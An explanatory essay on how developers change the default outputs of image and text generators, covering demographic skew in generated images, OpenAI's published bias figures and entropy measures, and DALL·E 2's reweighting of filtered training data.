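# Changing the default behaviour of image and text generators: data, tuning and product design

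## What a default is and where it can be changed

Generative models turn a short request, the prompt, into a picture or a passage of text. The prompt almost never specifies everything the output must contain. A picture of "a doctor" has to show someone of some apparent age, sex and skin colour, in some clothes and some room, but the prompt specifies hardly any of that. The model's default is whatever it tends to fill these gaps with. Text generators also have defaults, such as the length, tone and reading level of an answer when a question about photosynthesis doesn't specify them. Developers have tried for years to change such defaults by retraining models, adding hidden instructions and offering menus that let users choose.

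An under-specified prompt leaves out an attribute that the output must still have. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) studies how image models fill in such attributes, using prompts that a language model wrote to omit details such as gender, age, ethnicity, clothing colour, background, viewpoint and time of day. The default for such a prompt is a probability distribution, P(*a* | *x*), where *x* is the prompt and *a* is a possible value of the missing attribute, such as "woman". The practical way to estimate it is to run the same prompt many times and count how often each value appears. With a hundred images, the estimate of a share near one half has a standard error of about five percentage points, while a single image reveals almost nothing about the distribution. *DefaultShift* (2026), which compares image models with sped-up versions of themselves, includes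 sets of images that each look plausible on their own. The difference appears only across repeated samples, which cluster around a few colours.

### Defaults, fixed rules and plain mistakes

A default, unlike a fixed rule, changes when somebody asks for something else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference. Some defaults, such as tone and style, can change with the context alone. Others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, can change only with an explicit instruction. The refusal to help build a bomb is a fixed rule, which users are not supposed to be able to override however they phrase the request.

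A default also differs from a failure to follow the prompt. If a prompt asks for a female doctor and the image shows a man, the model has got a stated attribute wrong. If the prompt is "a doctor" and every image shows a man in a white coat, the images still fit the prompt. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls the first case attribute misalignment and the second attribute hallucination. "Hallucination" seems a poor word for the second, since any clear picture of a doctor has to give the person some appearance; the problem is that the model keeps choosing the same one. A model can follow requests well and still have poor defaults. *DIMCIM* (2025), a benchmark of variety in image models, found that models easily produce certain uncommon attributes on request but fail to produce them otherwise. It also found that some attributes, such as "open" or "closed", appear under a plain prompt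 but not when the prompt asks for them.

An adjective can change the default gender in generated images without specifying gender. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3.5, an openly available image generator, produced 98 men in 100 images of a surgeon. Adding "beautiful" to the prompt lowered the count to 75, and for cardiologists it lowered the count from 99 to 65. Nurses were female in all 100 images, whichever adjective was used. A default therefore depends on both the model and the wording of the prompt, and "the default for surgeons" is shorthand.

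### One prompt through the system

When a user types "a doctor" into a current image product, the image it returns depends on choices at seven points, some made years earlier.

Developers can first change a default when they collect and filter the training data. Image models learn from captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and LAION-400M is a public set of 400 million such pairs. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in it. The classifiers labelled about 42% of these people as men and 35% as women. White was the most common racial label at roughly 28%, four times the next most common, though more than half of the people were not assigned to any racial group. At this stage, a developer can add pictures, drop them, or reweight them so that some count more than others in training.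 Outsiders can check the result only if the developer publishes the data.

Pretraining, the first large training run, turns the data into a model. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, trace where a skew can enter. The text encoder converts words into numbers and may place "doctor" closer to men than to women. The core network learns the distribution of the images and may produce the most common case even more often than it appears in them. A compression step may discard details of skin tone, facial structure or dress that were rare in the data. Changing any of these usually requires another expensive training run, and only people who can test the model at length or inspect its internals can see the change.

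Post-training comes after that run and consists of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset or a new objective, and learning from human ratings. Raters like attractive pictures. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), an audit of 27 image systems, cites preference tuning and product-level optimisation as reasons to expect generated faces to be more attractive than photographed ones. The doctor may therefore look handsome even if nobody intended it. Users see at most a new version number when post-training changes a model.

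In a chat product, the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, come before the user's message. A sentence in the system prompt can change the tone of every answer or the people shown in every picture, without any training. Users normally cannot read the prompt unless the developer publishes it or somebody extracts it.

Some products use prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's request before the image is generated. For example, "a doctor" might become "a doctor who is Asian, in a bright clinic". A diversity instruction is added text that asks for people of varied sex, race or origin. It can leave the range too narrow (under-diversification), or it can vary something that the prompt or the historical facts have fixed (over-diversification), as happened with Google's Gemini in 2024. The developer decides whether the user sees the rewritten prompt.

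Sampling is the step that draws a particular picture from random noise. Its settings can change defaults even though they look purely technical, so a customer who buys faster images is unlikely to ask about such a change. *DefaultShift* compared two accelerated variants with a slower reference model on 32 occupation prompts with 64 random starting points. It measured the change in perceived skin tone on a scale where 0 means the same mix as the reference model and 1 means no overlap. The change was 0.111 for Turbo and 0.016 for Lightning, and the Lightning figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

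The last place to change a default is in the user's own settings, such as custom instructions and memory of earlier chats, which OpenAI treats as parts of the product outside the model itself. Users know about their custom instructions because they wrote them, but a remembered fact, such as the user's country, might change how the doctor is depicted without the user knowing.

Changes take less work the further along this route they are made, but they do not reliably become easier to see. Smith and colleagues fairly call prompt-level fixes a superficial patch, because they leave the associations inside the model unchanged. But a rewritten prompt is also one of the few interventions a user could read in plain words and undo, if the product showed it.

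### Four targets for "a doctor"

Anyone changing a default needs a target distribution, meaning the mix of outputs they want for the prompt. Technical papers often don't specify one. *FairGen* (2025), for example, offers a method for holding an image model to any chosen mix but leaves the definition of a fair mix outside its scope. Four possible targets are the mix in the training data, real-world statistics, equal shares and the mix in the user's own locality, each of which gives a specific proportion of male and female doctors.

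Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, sampled pictures from LAION whose captions mention a doctor and found that 40.8% showed women. In 2023, women made up over half of doctors for the first time on average across the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A default based on equal shares would show 50% women, while one based on local figures could show over 70% in Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania and around 25% in Japan or Korea.

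In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) measure the gap between a result and a declared target as Σ(*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)², where *pᵢ* is the observed share of group *i* and *qᵢ* is its target share. A score of 0 is a perfect match. They use the measure for skin tone, but it works as well for sex. The table applies it to three prompts that Seshadri and colleagues gave to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The share of women was 33.7% for "A photo of the face of a doctor", 3.8% for "a portrait photo of a doctor", and 57.6% for "a photo of a doctor at work".

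| Target | Women per 100 images | Error, "face" | Error, "portrait" | Error, "at work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 41 | 0.010 | 0.274 | 0.056 |
| Real-world statistics (OECD average) | just over 50 | about 0.05 | about 0.43 | about 0.01 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 0.053 | 0.427 | 0.012 |
| Locality: Baltic countries (taken as 70%) | 70 | 0.264 | 0.876 | 0.031 |
| Locality: Japan or Korea (taken as 25%) | 25 | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.213 |

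Of the three wordings, "at work" comes closest to the Baltic target but is the worst for Japan. Measuring the model alone cannot settle which of these judgments to accept.

The OECD average and equal shares happen to coincide for sex but differ for race. The system that Nizam and Davis built uses a language model to look up the make-up of an occupation in a place the user names, with sources and a confidence score. In their worked example, "doctor" returns 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A hundred images would include about six Black doctors, compared with 25 if the four labels had equal shares. Where no reliable statistics exist, as for "a smiling person", the system uses equal shares of six skin tones, about 16.7% each, unless the user sets something else.

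Each of these targets has a drawback. The training data record what people put on the web. Real-world statistics go out of date (the OECD average crossed one half only in 2023), and someone has to choose which country's to use. Equal shares are simple but match few actual places. A local target requires knowing where the user is, and even then a designer in Seoul may be working for a client in Riga. In a survey of the field, Smith and colleagues found that one group of automated audits adopts equal shares without justifying that target well. They add that most studies measure distance from an ideal without specifying how much is acceptable.

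### Does leaving the model alone count as neutral?

Developers can avoid choosing a target by leaving the model's defaults alone. The case for this is better than critics usually admit, because any deliberate target is somebody's contestable view, while an untouched model follows what a great many people photographed and captioned.

A generator's defaults do seem to follow its training data closely. Seshadri and colleagues compared generated pictures for 62 occupations with training pictures for the same occupations, and Stable Diffusion appeared to exaggerate the skew between men and women by 12.57 percentage points on average. But captions tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. Captions indicated sex for 68% of the training examples of female mechanics, against 30% for male ones. A prompt that doesn't mention sex resembles the captions that don't, and the pictures with those captions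 lean further toward the stereotype. When the comparison left out captions that indicated sex, the gap fell to 8.66 points. When it also kept only the captions closest in wording to the prompts, the gap fell to 4.35, and with the captions themselves as prompts it was 0.68. Most of the apparent exaggeration came from the difference between how people write captions and how they write prompts. The survey by Smith and colleagues still lists this paper's engineer example, with 25% women in the data and about 10% in the output, as a case of amplification, though the paper argues against that reading. Girrbach and colleagues likewise found that a straight-line fit on how often men and women appear with a word in the data predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

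All this supports fidelity to the data, but that fidelity is not neutral because the data are not. Women make up a smaller share of the doctors shown in LAION than of doctors in OECD countries. People the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appear with crime-related captions about three times as often as expected from their overall share.

Users also don't type captions, and the paper acknowledges that practitioners are unlikely to write the kind of prompts on which the 0.68 figure depends. With ordinary short prompts, the share of women among the doctors generated by the same unmodified model ranged from 3.8% to 57.6%, so it is hard to say which output reflects the record.

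Developers always adjust their commercial products in some way. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 13 such products the same 75 gender-neutral prompts, and the share of men in the images ranged from 46.7% to 73.3%. With about 75 images per model, the standard error is close to six percentage points, so the ranking of the models in the middle is unreliable, but the highest and lowest shares are far apart. Contreras attributes the spread to design choices. Different training data could also produce it, though choosing the data is itself a design choice.

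A default that nobody has changed may well be unintended, but it can still favour some people over others. Once a developer has measured who appears by default, as OpenAI has, and decides to keep the result, it is harder to call it unintended.

### Cars, toasters and teddy bears

A better mix of faces may not settle the matter, because stereotypes could also appear in pictures without people. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five image models on pictures meant to contain no people, using eight objects: cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. Each object had one plain prompt ("car, one product only, no people") and nine that named an owner by age, sex or ethnicity ("car for women", "car for elderly"). Each model made twenty images per prompt, for a total of 8,000. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, then labelled eight attributes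 in each image, such as colour, body type and background. Human reviewers agreed with 92.3% of a sample of 1,040 labels.

The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and increases as they diverge. For each group of owners, the study compares the group's objects with those from the plain prompt and averages the divergence over the attributes. Objects for middle-aged people were closest to the plain ones, at 0.222, followed by those for White people (0.234) and men (0.266). Objects for women scored 0.295 and those for elderly people 0.302. In one of the clearest cases, OpenAI's GPT Image-1 produced a sedan in all 20 plain images of a car and all 20 for middle-aged owners, but 20 hatchbacks for young adults.

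The finding is strong for age and for White owners, but weaker for men. On average, objects for Asian people (0.269) and young adults (0.270) are about as close to the plain objects as those for men are. The closeness to men comes mostly from two models, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL. In a third, Flux 2 Pro, plain objects were closer to those for women (0.286) than to those for men (0.317). In permutation tests, which reshuffle the labels to see what chance alone would give, 269 of 360 comparisons were significant at the 1% level, but only 18 of 72 were for Stable Diffusion XL. Part of the result may also arise because "for middle-aged people" is a weak cue that changes little in the output, regardless of whose taste the plain car reflects.

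Naming an owner often made the images more uniform. In 852 cases, 26.6% of the total, all 20 images had the same value for an attribute. For example, all 20 of Flux's women's laptops were rose gold. Some of these cases may be harmless, since the attributes include whether the object has text on it. Images from Stable Diffusion XL and Google's Imagen 4 looked more varied, but 56.4% and 22.2% of them, respectively, broke the instruction to show a single product and no people, so some of the variety came from not following the prompt.

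Choi and colleagues then tried to reduce the skew in the most skewed cases by adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt. Differences between groups of owners fell by 30.9% on average. Within groups, GPT Image-1's designs became 9.9% more uniform, as its cars for men and for women converged on one safe design, while Flux's became slightly more varied. The changes within groups were not statistically significant overall, but they are a reason not to judge a new default by a single number.

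### Three yardsticks

Quality, cultural specificity and transparency are the measures that matter most when a developer changes a default. Quality means that the output still looks or reads well and still matches the request. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs* (Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü, 2025) plots quality against fairness for many settings of several image models. Most of the default settings were dominated, meaning that another setting did better on one measure and no worse on the other. A fairer mix therefore need not reduce quality, at least at first. The paper's fairness score, normalised entropy, is highest when all groups are equally common, so using it makes equal shares the target.

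Cultural specificity is how well an output fits a particular place and the variety within it. A quality score can miss this entirely. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* gives a tall, white, tiered cake as a typical output for "a wedding cake", which matches the prompt perfectly but imposes one culture's template. Instructing a model to add culture risks cultural flattening, where a few markers stand in for a people whatever the subject. For example, GPT Image-1 wrote "Latinx Time" on clocks for Latinx owners and put Japanese script on laptops for Asian owners.

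Transparency means that people outside the company can learn that a default has changed, what the target is, and how closely the outputs match it. Nizam and Davis's system stores the original prompt, the rewritten versions, the target shares and their sources in a file that anyone with access can audit. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec partly so that people can tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. But it says its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, so someone still has to run prompts and count the results to find out how the models behave.

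## OpenAI's figures on who appears in images by default

In March 2025, OpenAI counted who appears by default in images made by its own products. ChatGPT had just begun to make images with GPT-4o, the model that also wrote its answers, instead of passing requests to a separate image model, DALL·E 3. OpenAI describes a new model's risks, and its own tests of them, in a system card. The bias section of its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) compares the two systems.

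The test used two sets of under-specified prompts, one asking for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and the other for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and used automatic tools to sort the people in the images by apparent sex, race and skin tone. The race categories come from FairFace, a public dataset of faces, and the skin tones from the Monk scale, which OpenAI reports in four bands from light to very dark. These labels are guesses from appearance, and OpenAI doesn't report their error rate or the number of prompts.

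### Three ways to count

The simplest measure is the class share, the percentage of all the people in a set of images who fall into each class. The second is the frequency of heterogeneous outputs, the share of prompts whose 20 images include more than one value of the attribute. A prompt counts as heterogeneous whether it gives 19 men and one woman or ten of each. This standard is easy to meet, since a prompt that produces a woman only 5% of the time still has a 64% chance of producing at least one in 20 images.

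The third measure, Shannon entropy, takes the proportions into account. For *k* classes with shares *pᵢ*, it is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *k*

OpenAI doesn't give the formula, but its score is 0 when everyone falls into one class and 1 when all classes are equally common. Dividing the entropy by log *k*, where *k* is the number of classes, produces that scale. Twenty pictures of a doctor would then score 0.81 with 15 men and five women, 0.29 with 19 men and one woman, and 0 with 20 men.

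The table first gives the share of the most common class, which was always male, White or light-skinned, and then the other two measures. Each cell shows DALL·E 3 first and GPT-4o second.

| Prompts and attribute | Most common class | Heterogeneous prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, sex | 86% → 79% male | 35% → 46% | 0.17 → 0.27 |
| Individuals, race | 90% → 67% White | 52% → 85% | 0.13 → 0.36 |
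| Individuals, skin tone | 90% → 59% light | 61% → 96% | 0.18 → 0.50 |
| Groups, sex | 61% → 56% male | 95% → 100% | 0.82 → 0.95 |
| Groups, race | 81% → 64% White | 80% → 100% | 0.27 → 0.50 |
| Groups, skin tone | 88% → 62% light | 89% → 100% | 0.26 → 0.61 |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-4o shows less bias than DALL·E 3 on all of its metrics. This is true of entropy and heterogeneity, but the changes in class shares are mixed. Among individuals, the White share fell by 23 points, and the Black share's rise from 0% to 19% accounts for most of that drop. The East Asian share fell from 7% to 2% among individuals and from 13% to 4% in groups. Neither system produced a measurable share of Southeast Asian people or of people with very dark skin. Entropy can rise while a particular group nearly disappears, because it depends only on the sizes of the shares and not on which groups hold them.

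The group figures look much better than the individual ones, partly because the group pictures contain more people. Twenty pictures of three construction workers show 60 people, so a second sex or race has three times as many chances to appear. The entropy of 0.95 for sex is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o seems to have included women readily when drawing several people, but much less readily when drawing one.

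OpenAI's earlier *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes people who tended to look White, young and female. In 2025, however, OpenAI counted 86% men among the individuals that DALL·E 3 produced. The 2023 description drew on pictures that early users had asked for, while the 2025 count used a fixed test set, and the different requests could account for much of the reversal. OpenAI had also tuned ChatGPT in 2023 to write more varied people into users' prompts. Neither card reconciles the two findings. The "79% male" figure describes results for one set of prompts, not the share of men in everything ChatGPT drew.

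### Why 79% men can go with an entropy of 0.27

GPT-4o's individuals were 79% male and 21% female. Putting those shares into the formula gives

−(0.79 log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 log₂ 0.21) ≈ 0.74

but OpenAI reports 0.27. Another choice of logarithm cannot explain the gap, because equal shares have to score 1. The likely reason is that OpenAI worked out the entropy of each prompt's 20 images separately and then averaged over the prompts. This is an inference. OpenAI does say that it computes class probabilities for images "generated against the same prompt", which fits, but it doesn't spell out the averaging.

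Entropy averaged across prompts can be far lower than the entropy of the pooled images. Suppose a test has 100 prompts with 20 images each. Forty prompts always give men, 14 always give women, and the other 46 give 17 men and three women each. The pooled images are 79% male, both sexes appear for 46% of the prompts, as OpenAI found, and the average entropy is 0.28. These prompt counts are invented, and other combinations would also fit, but the example shows that OpenAI's three figures are compatible.

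The heterogeneity figure points the same way without any guess about the averaging. If every prompt had the same 79/21 mix, about 99% of prompts would show both sexes within 20 images. OpenAI counted 46%. More than half of the prompts for individuals therefore gave only one sex in 20 tries. (Small samples do push entropy down a little, by about 0.04 for two classes and 20 images, which is nowhere near enough.)

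This matters because users see only the images for their own prompt. If someone asks GPT-4o for a nurse, a surplus of men among its engineers doesn't make the nurses any more balanced. A developer could bring the overall share of men down to 50% by making half of the occupations always male and the other half always female. The class share would then look perfect, but the average entropy would be zero.

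The same arithmetic suggests that, for a given prompt, sex varies least of the three attributes. For GPT-4o's individuals, the pooled shares give an entropy of about 0.53 for race and 0.67 for skin tone, against reported values of 0.36 and 0.50. Those gaps are much smaller than the one for sex, and small samples may explain more of them because race and skin tone have more classes. If the inference about averaging is right, the wording of a prompt largely determined whether GPT-4o drew a man or a woman, while skin tone varied more from one picture to the next.

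It also limits what anyone can conclude from the fall from 86% to 79%. When images from the same prompt resemble each other so closely, the precision of the pooled share depends mainly on the number of prompts, and running each prompt more often barely helps. With 100 prompts like the invented ones, the standard error would be about three percentage points. Comparing two models on the same prompts gives a more precise result, but without the number of prompts, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the margin of error for the improvement.

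### The founding fathers

A model could do well on all these measures by varying the race and sex of the people in its images, whatever the request. OpenAI therefore ran another test, using prompts that make a person's race or sex clear without stating it, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The people in the images had the expected attributes 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% of the time for GPT-4o. Variety counts as an error in this test, so the ideal result is no heterogeneous prompts and an entropy of 0. Google's Gemini had failed conspicuously on prompts of this kind a year earlier.

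Neither result means much without the other. A generator that always drew a White man would do well on the founding fathers but badly on the doctors, and one that drew people at random would do the reverse. GPT-4o improved on both, so its extra variety cannot have come just from mixing people indiscriminately. This is the most persuasive finding in the bias section.

OpenAI says that GPT-4o "saturates" the test, meaning there is little room left to improve. That may be because the prompts are clear-cut, since OpenAI chose contexts it regards as demographically uniform. Many requests fall between those contexts and an open prompt such as "a doctor". Most doctors in a Chicago hospital in the 1950s were White men, but some were not, and neither test measures whether a model gets that proportion about right. A correct match on race also wouldn't reveal cultural flattening, because a picture of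 an Indian person could pass even if the model relied on very few markers of dress and setting.

The test also does not apply to explicit requests. If a user asks for women among the founding fathers, OpenAI expects the model to draw them, even though the result is historically wrong.

### A planned remedy and a local target

OpenAI acknowledged that the images still favoured men and said it would work on the problem "in the coming months". It planned to change post-training, in part by adding more diverse examples to the data, whereas for DALL·E 3 it had relied on prompt revision. Post-training might weaken the association between words such as "doctor" and men, but users can't see its effect spelled out in the conversation.

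For sex, OpenAI said it would judge its progress by heterogeneity and entropy. It wrote that its data do not imply a single correct balance and that it expected scores to fall between the extremes. But in practice, trying to raise entropy makes equal shares the target, as in the benchmark by Bochernitsan and colleagues.

In the longer term, OpenAI wanted the defaults for under-specified prompts to become "more localized to any one user's particular location". Entropy is a poor guide to that. 25% women and 75% women both score 0.81, so a default that matched the sex ratio of Japan's doctors would get the same score as one that reversed it. At an average of 0.27, raising entropy and matching the local population are still mostly compatible aims for sex, because nearly any plausible local mix of doctors is more even than that. The aims conflict sooner for race. In a country where almost everyone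 belongs to one group, an accurate local default would have low entropy and so would count as a step backwards on OpenAI's chosen kind of measure.

OpenAI said it also wanted to test whether the model respects what users state in their prompts and settings, but the published figures cover only the defaults.

### The cards of 2026

OpenAI has replaced its image model several times since then. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) has no section on bias and no figures on who appears in its images. It covers whether the safeguards stop forbidden images, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and how others can recognise its images as generated. In the standard mode, OpenAI made 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and 99.1% either complied with the rules or were caught by the safeguards.

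OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, follows much the same plan. It reports results for nine policy areas, including hate, violence and political content, and adds a test of knowledge about cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that 1.09% of test prompts led to an unsafe picture reaching the user with one of the two new models, compared with 1.64% with Images 2.0. The card again gives no demographic figures. The results for hate cannot replace them, because those tests check for pictures that break a rule, and a series of twenty pictures showing only male surgeons would not break any.

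Images 2.6 followed in November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page describes its system card as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, the same subjects as the two earlier cards. Use has grown since those cards, and OpenAI puts it at 4 billion images a week in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If only one image in a hundred shows a single person whose sex the prompt left open, that makes 40 million such images a week. A shift of seven percentage points, the size of the change in 2025, would alter 2.8 million of them.

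Google also publishes model cards for its image generators. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, released in February 2026, lists limitations such as occasionally confusing left and right, and mentions evaluations and adversarial tests done with the company's safety and responsibility teams. A user can spot a left-right mistake in one picture, but would have to compare many pictures to notice a skewed default.

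OpenAI's two cards omit the tests it ran in 2025, but this is weak evidence about the models themselves. OpenAI may still run those tests internally, and it may have added the diverse examples it planned. The September card describes the training data only in general terms, as a filtered mix of public material and material from partners, users, trainers and researchers. Neither card indicates whether the share of men in the images has gone up or down since 2025.

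The old figures don't carry over to Images 2.0, which introduced a mode in which the system can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before drawing. This adds another stage that can affect what "a doctor" looks like, so quoting 79% male for ChatGPT today is a guess. OpenAI publicly set itself a task and named the measures for it, but outsiders can't check from its cards of April and September 2026 whether it succeeded.

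Outsiders can still do their own counts, as Contreras did for 13 products. A test with 100 prompts and 20 images per prompt would need 2,000 images, which a small research group could manage. It would not reproduce OpenAI's series, because OpenAI published only a few of its prompts. It also would not show what caused any change, since new training examples, a hidden instruction or a reasoning step that rewrites the request could each produce the same pictures.

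## DALL·E 2: reweighting the training data

In 2022, OpenAI found that a safety measure, filtering violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2, had changed who appeared in the model's images by default. The data consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. To filter it, OpenAI built classifiers, starting from a few hundred positive and negative examples per category, and set them to catch nearly all the bad images even if they discarded many harmless ones. It reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

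To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, a predecessor of DALL·E 2, with identical settings, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

OpenAI suspected that women appear more often than men in sexualised pictures on the web, and that its classifiers might also be biased. Either would make the filters discard more pictures of women. OpenAI could use the captions to check this, because the filters had processed only the images. After filtering, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" was 6% less frequent.

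Mentions of "woman" therefore fell by about 8.5% relative to mentions of "man". This confirms the direction of the skew, but the change is small compared with the change in the images of CEOs. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would still have made up 48% of the mentions afterwards. The filters may have removed an especially large share of the pictures of businesswomen, or the model may have exaggerated a modest shift in its data; OpenAI's figures are compatible with both explanations.

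### From a classifier's guess to a weight

OpenAI responded by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training, and it used cats and dogs as an example. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. That leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs, so a model trained on them would probably draw too many cats. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits each example. Multiplying the loss for every dog by 2 has the same effect as showing each dog twice, which restores the balance.

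With real data, nobody has a list of the categories that a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore estimated the weights with another classifier, much as Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) had done in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. The classifier sees images drawn equally from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and estimates which dataset each one came from. Let *u*(*x*) be how common images like *x* are in the unfiltered data, and *f*(*x*) how common they are in the filtered data. By Bayes' rule, the ideal estimate is

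P(unfiltered | *x*) = *u*(*x*) / (*u*(*x*) + *f*(*x*))

and P(filtered | *x*) is the same with *f*(*x*) on top. Dividing one by the other gives the weight:

*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*) = *u*(*x*) / *f*(*x*)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being "unfiltered", the probability of "filtered" is 0.2 and the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each one left in the filtered data counts four times. Since *f*(*x*) × *w*(*x*) = *u*(*x*), the weighted loss on the filtered data has the same average as the plain loss on the unfiltered data.

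In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered photos and a third of the filtered ones, so their weight is 1.5. Cats go from a half to two-thirds, so their weight is 0.75, and a dog photo again counts twice as much as a cat photo.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. A perfect one would learn the filter's exact rule and identify every image it had removed. Each of the 75 remaining photos is 1/200 of the unfiltered data and 1/75 of the filtered data, so each would get a weight of 0.375, and the mix would stay at two-thirds cats. A classifier that couldn't distinguish the two datasets at all would also give every photo the same weight. A useful classifier can distinguish dogs from cats, but not the dogs the filter would remove from those it would keep. OpenAI used a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum, on image features from a small version of CLIP.

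Reweighting also can't help if a filter removes every picture of some kind, because no examples remain to be weighted.

### What the caption counts can show

OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, and the model's images came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts where the company had noticed bias. It then repeated the caption count, multiplying each occurrence of a word by the weight of its image. The reduction for "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%. For "man" it went from 6% to −1%, so the word was now slightly more common than before filtering. (OpenAI's own sentence on this result puts the two words in the wrong order, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* matches them correctly.) Relative to "man", "woman" was now down by about 2% instead of 8.5%, so the weights removed roughly three-quarters of the skew. The classifier had never seen the captions,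 so this is a reasonably independent check.

Counting words in captions is still only a proxy, as OpenAI acknowledged. The counts describe the training data, not the pictures the model makes. Captions also tend to mention sex when it is unexpected, as Seshadri and colleagues found, so counting the word "woman" misses many pictures of women. The weights could also restore the total by boosting pictures of women at the beach, for example, while leaving the proportion of women in pictures of executives as the filter left it. OpenAI chose the words by hand and reported an improvement for most but not all of them.

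Even perfect weights would only restore the balance of the unfiltered data, in which CEOs were already mostly men. OpenAI said so, and left the bias in the original data as a harder problem outside the scope of this work. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reports that in the examples OpenAI published with the April 2022 preview of DALL·E 2, "CEO" produced only white-passing men in suits and "nurse" produced women. Reweighting to match the unfiltered data would probably not prevent such pictures.

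OpenAI soon added a system-level technique for prompts that don't specify race or gender, which it announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. For DALL·E 3, in 2023, it also loosened the broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation. This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women, because the filters removed fewer pictures of them.

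### Aiming at a different mix

Reweighting can also aim for group shares that differ from those in the original data. Each group's weight is its target share divided by its current share. Women made up 40.8% of the doctors that Seshadri and colleagues sampled from LAION. For equal shares, each picture of a female doctor would need a weight of 50/40.8, or about 1.23, and each picture of a male doctor about 0.84. For the Baltic target of 70% women, the weights would be 1.72 and 0.51.

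The arithmetic of reweighting is easy, but balancing a dataset by sex or race requires labels for the people in each picture. OpenAI didn't need such labels for DALL·E 2 because it already knew which dataset every image came from. Producing them takes a lot of work. Girrbach and colleagues had three vision-language models label 3 million detected people by sex and 7 million images by race, kept mostly the cases where all three agreed, and trained classifiers on a selection of those. On test images, the classifier for sex was right 97.2% of the time and the one for race 87.4%. When two people labelled a sample by race, they agreed with each other barely more than with the classifier (0.654 against 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). A better classifier may not help much if people disagree about the right label.

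The data also need enough examples of every group. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pictures of doctors show people from some group, and the target is 25%. Each of the ten needs a weight of 25, while the other 990 get about 0.76. The ten then count as 250 pictures, but they still contain only ten people. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², the whole weighted set holds about as much information as 147 pictures. The model might also reproduce the ten almost exactly, because a weight of 25 acts much like 25 copies. OpenAI found that earlier models sometimes reproduced training images, and that all of the reproduced images had near-duplicates in the data.

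Choi, Grover and colleagues avoid labelling the main dataset by using a small reference set that already has the desired mix. A classifier compares the two sets, and its output determines the weights, as before. OpenAI's version is a special case that uses the unfiltered data as the reference set. They tested the method on photos of celebrities, with a main set that was 90% women and an evenly split reference set. A model trained without weights produced 67% women. With weights, a sample of 100 faces had 52 women and 48 men. Image quality fell slightly, and the men resembled each other more than the women did, because the model had learned from fewer examples of men. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces.

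Whoever assembles the reference set still chooses the target. In this experiment, the researchers built the set using the labels that came with the photos.

### What balancing does to encoders

The largest controlled tests of data balancing used image-text encoders such as CLIP, which match images with text but cannot generate images. The results are relevant to image generators, which often use similar encoders to interpret prompts, but do not show what a generator trained on the same data would produce.

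For *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues trained more than 150 encoders on original and balanced data. They distinguish two kinds of skew. Representation bias is the largest gap between a group's share of the data and its target share. Association bias is the largest difference between how often a label, such as "doctor", applies to members of a group and how often it applies to everyone else. A dataset with 500 men and 500 women has no representation bias if the target is equal shares. But if 80 men and 20 women are doctors, the association bias is 80/500 − 20/500 = 0.12. OpenAI's counts of "woman" and "man" concern representation bias, while the problem with "a ceo" is association bias.

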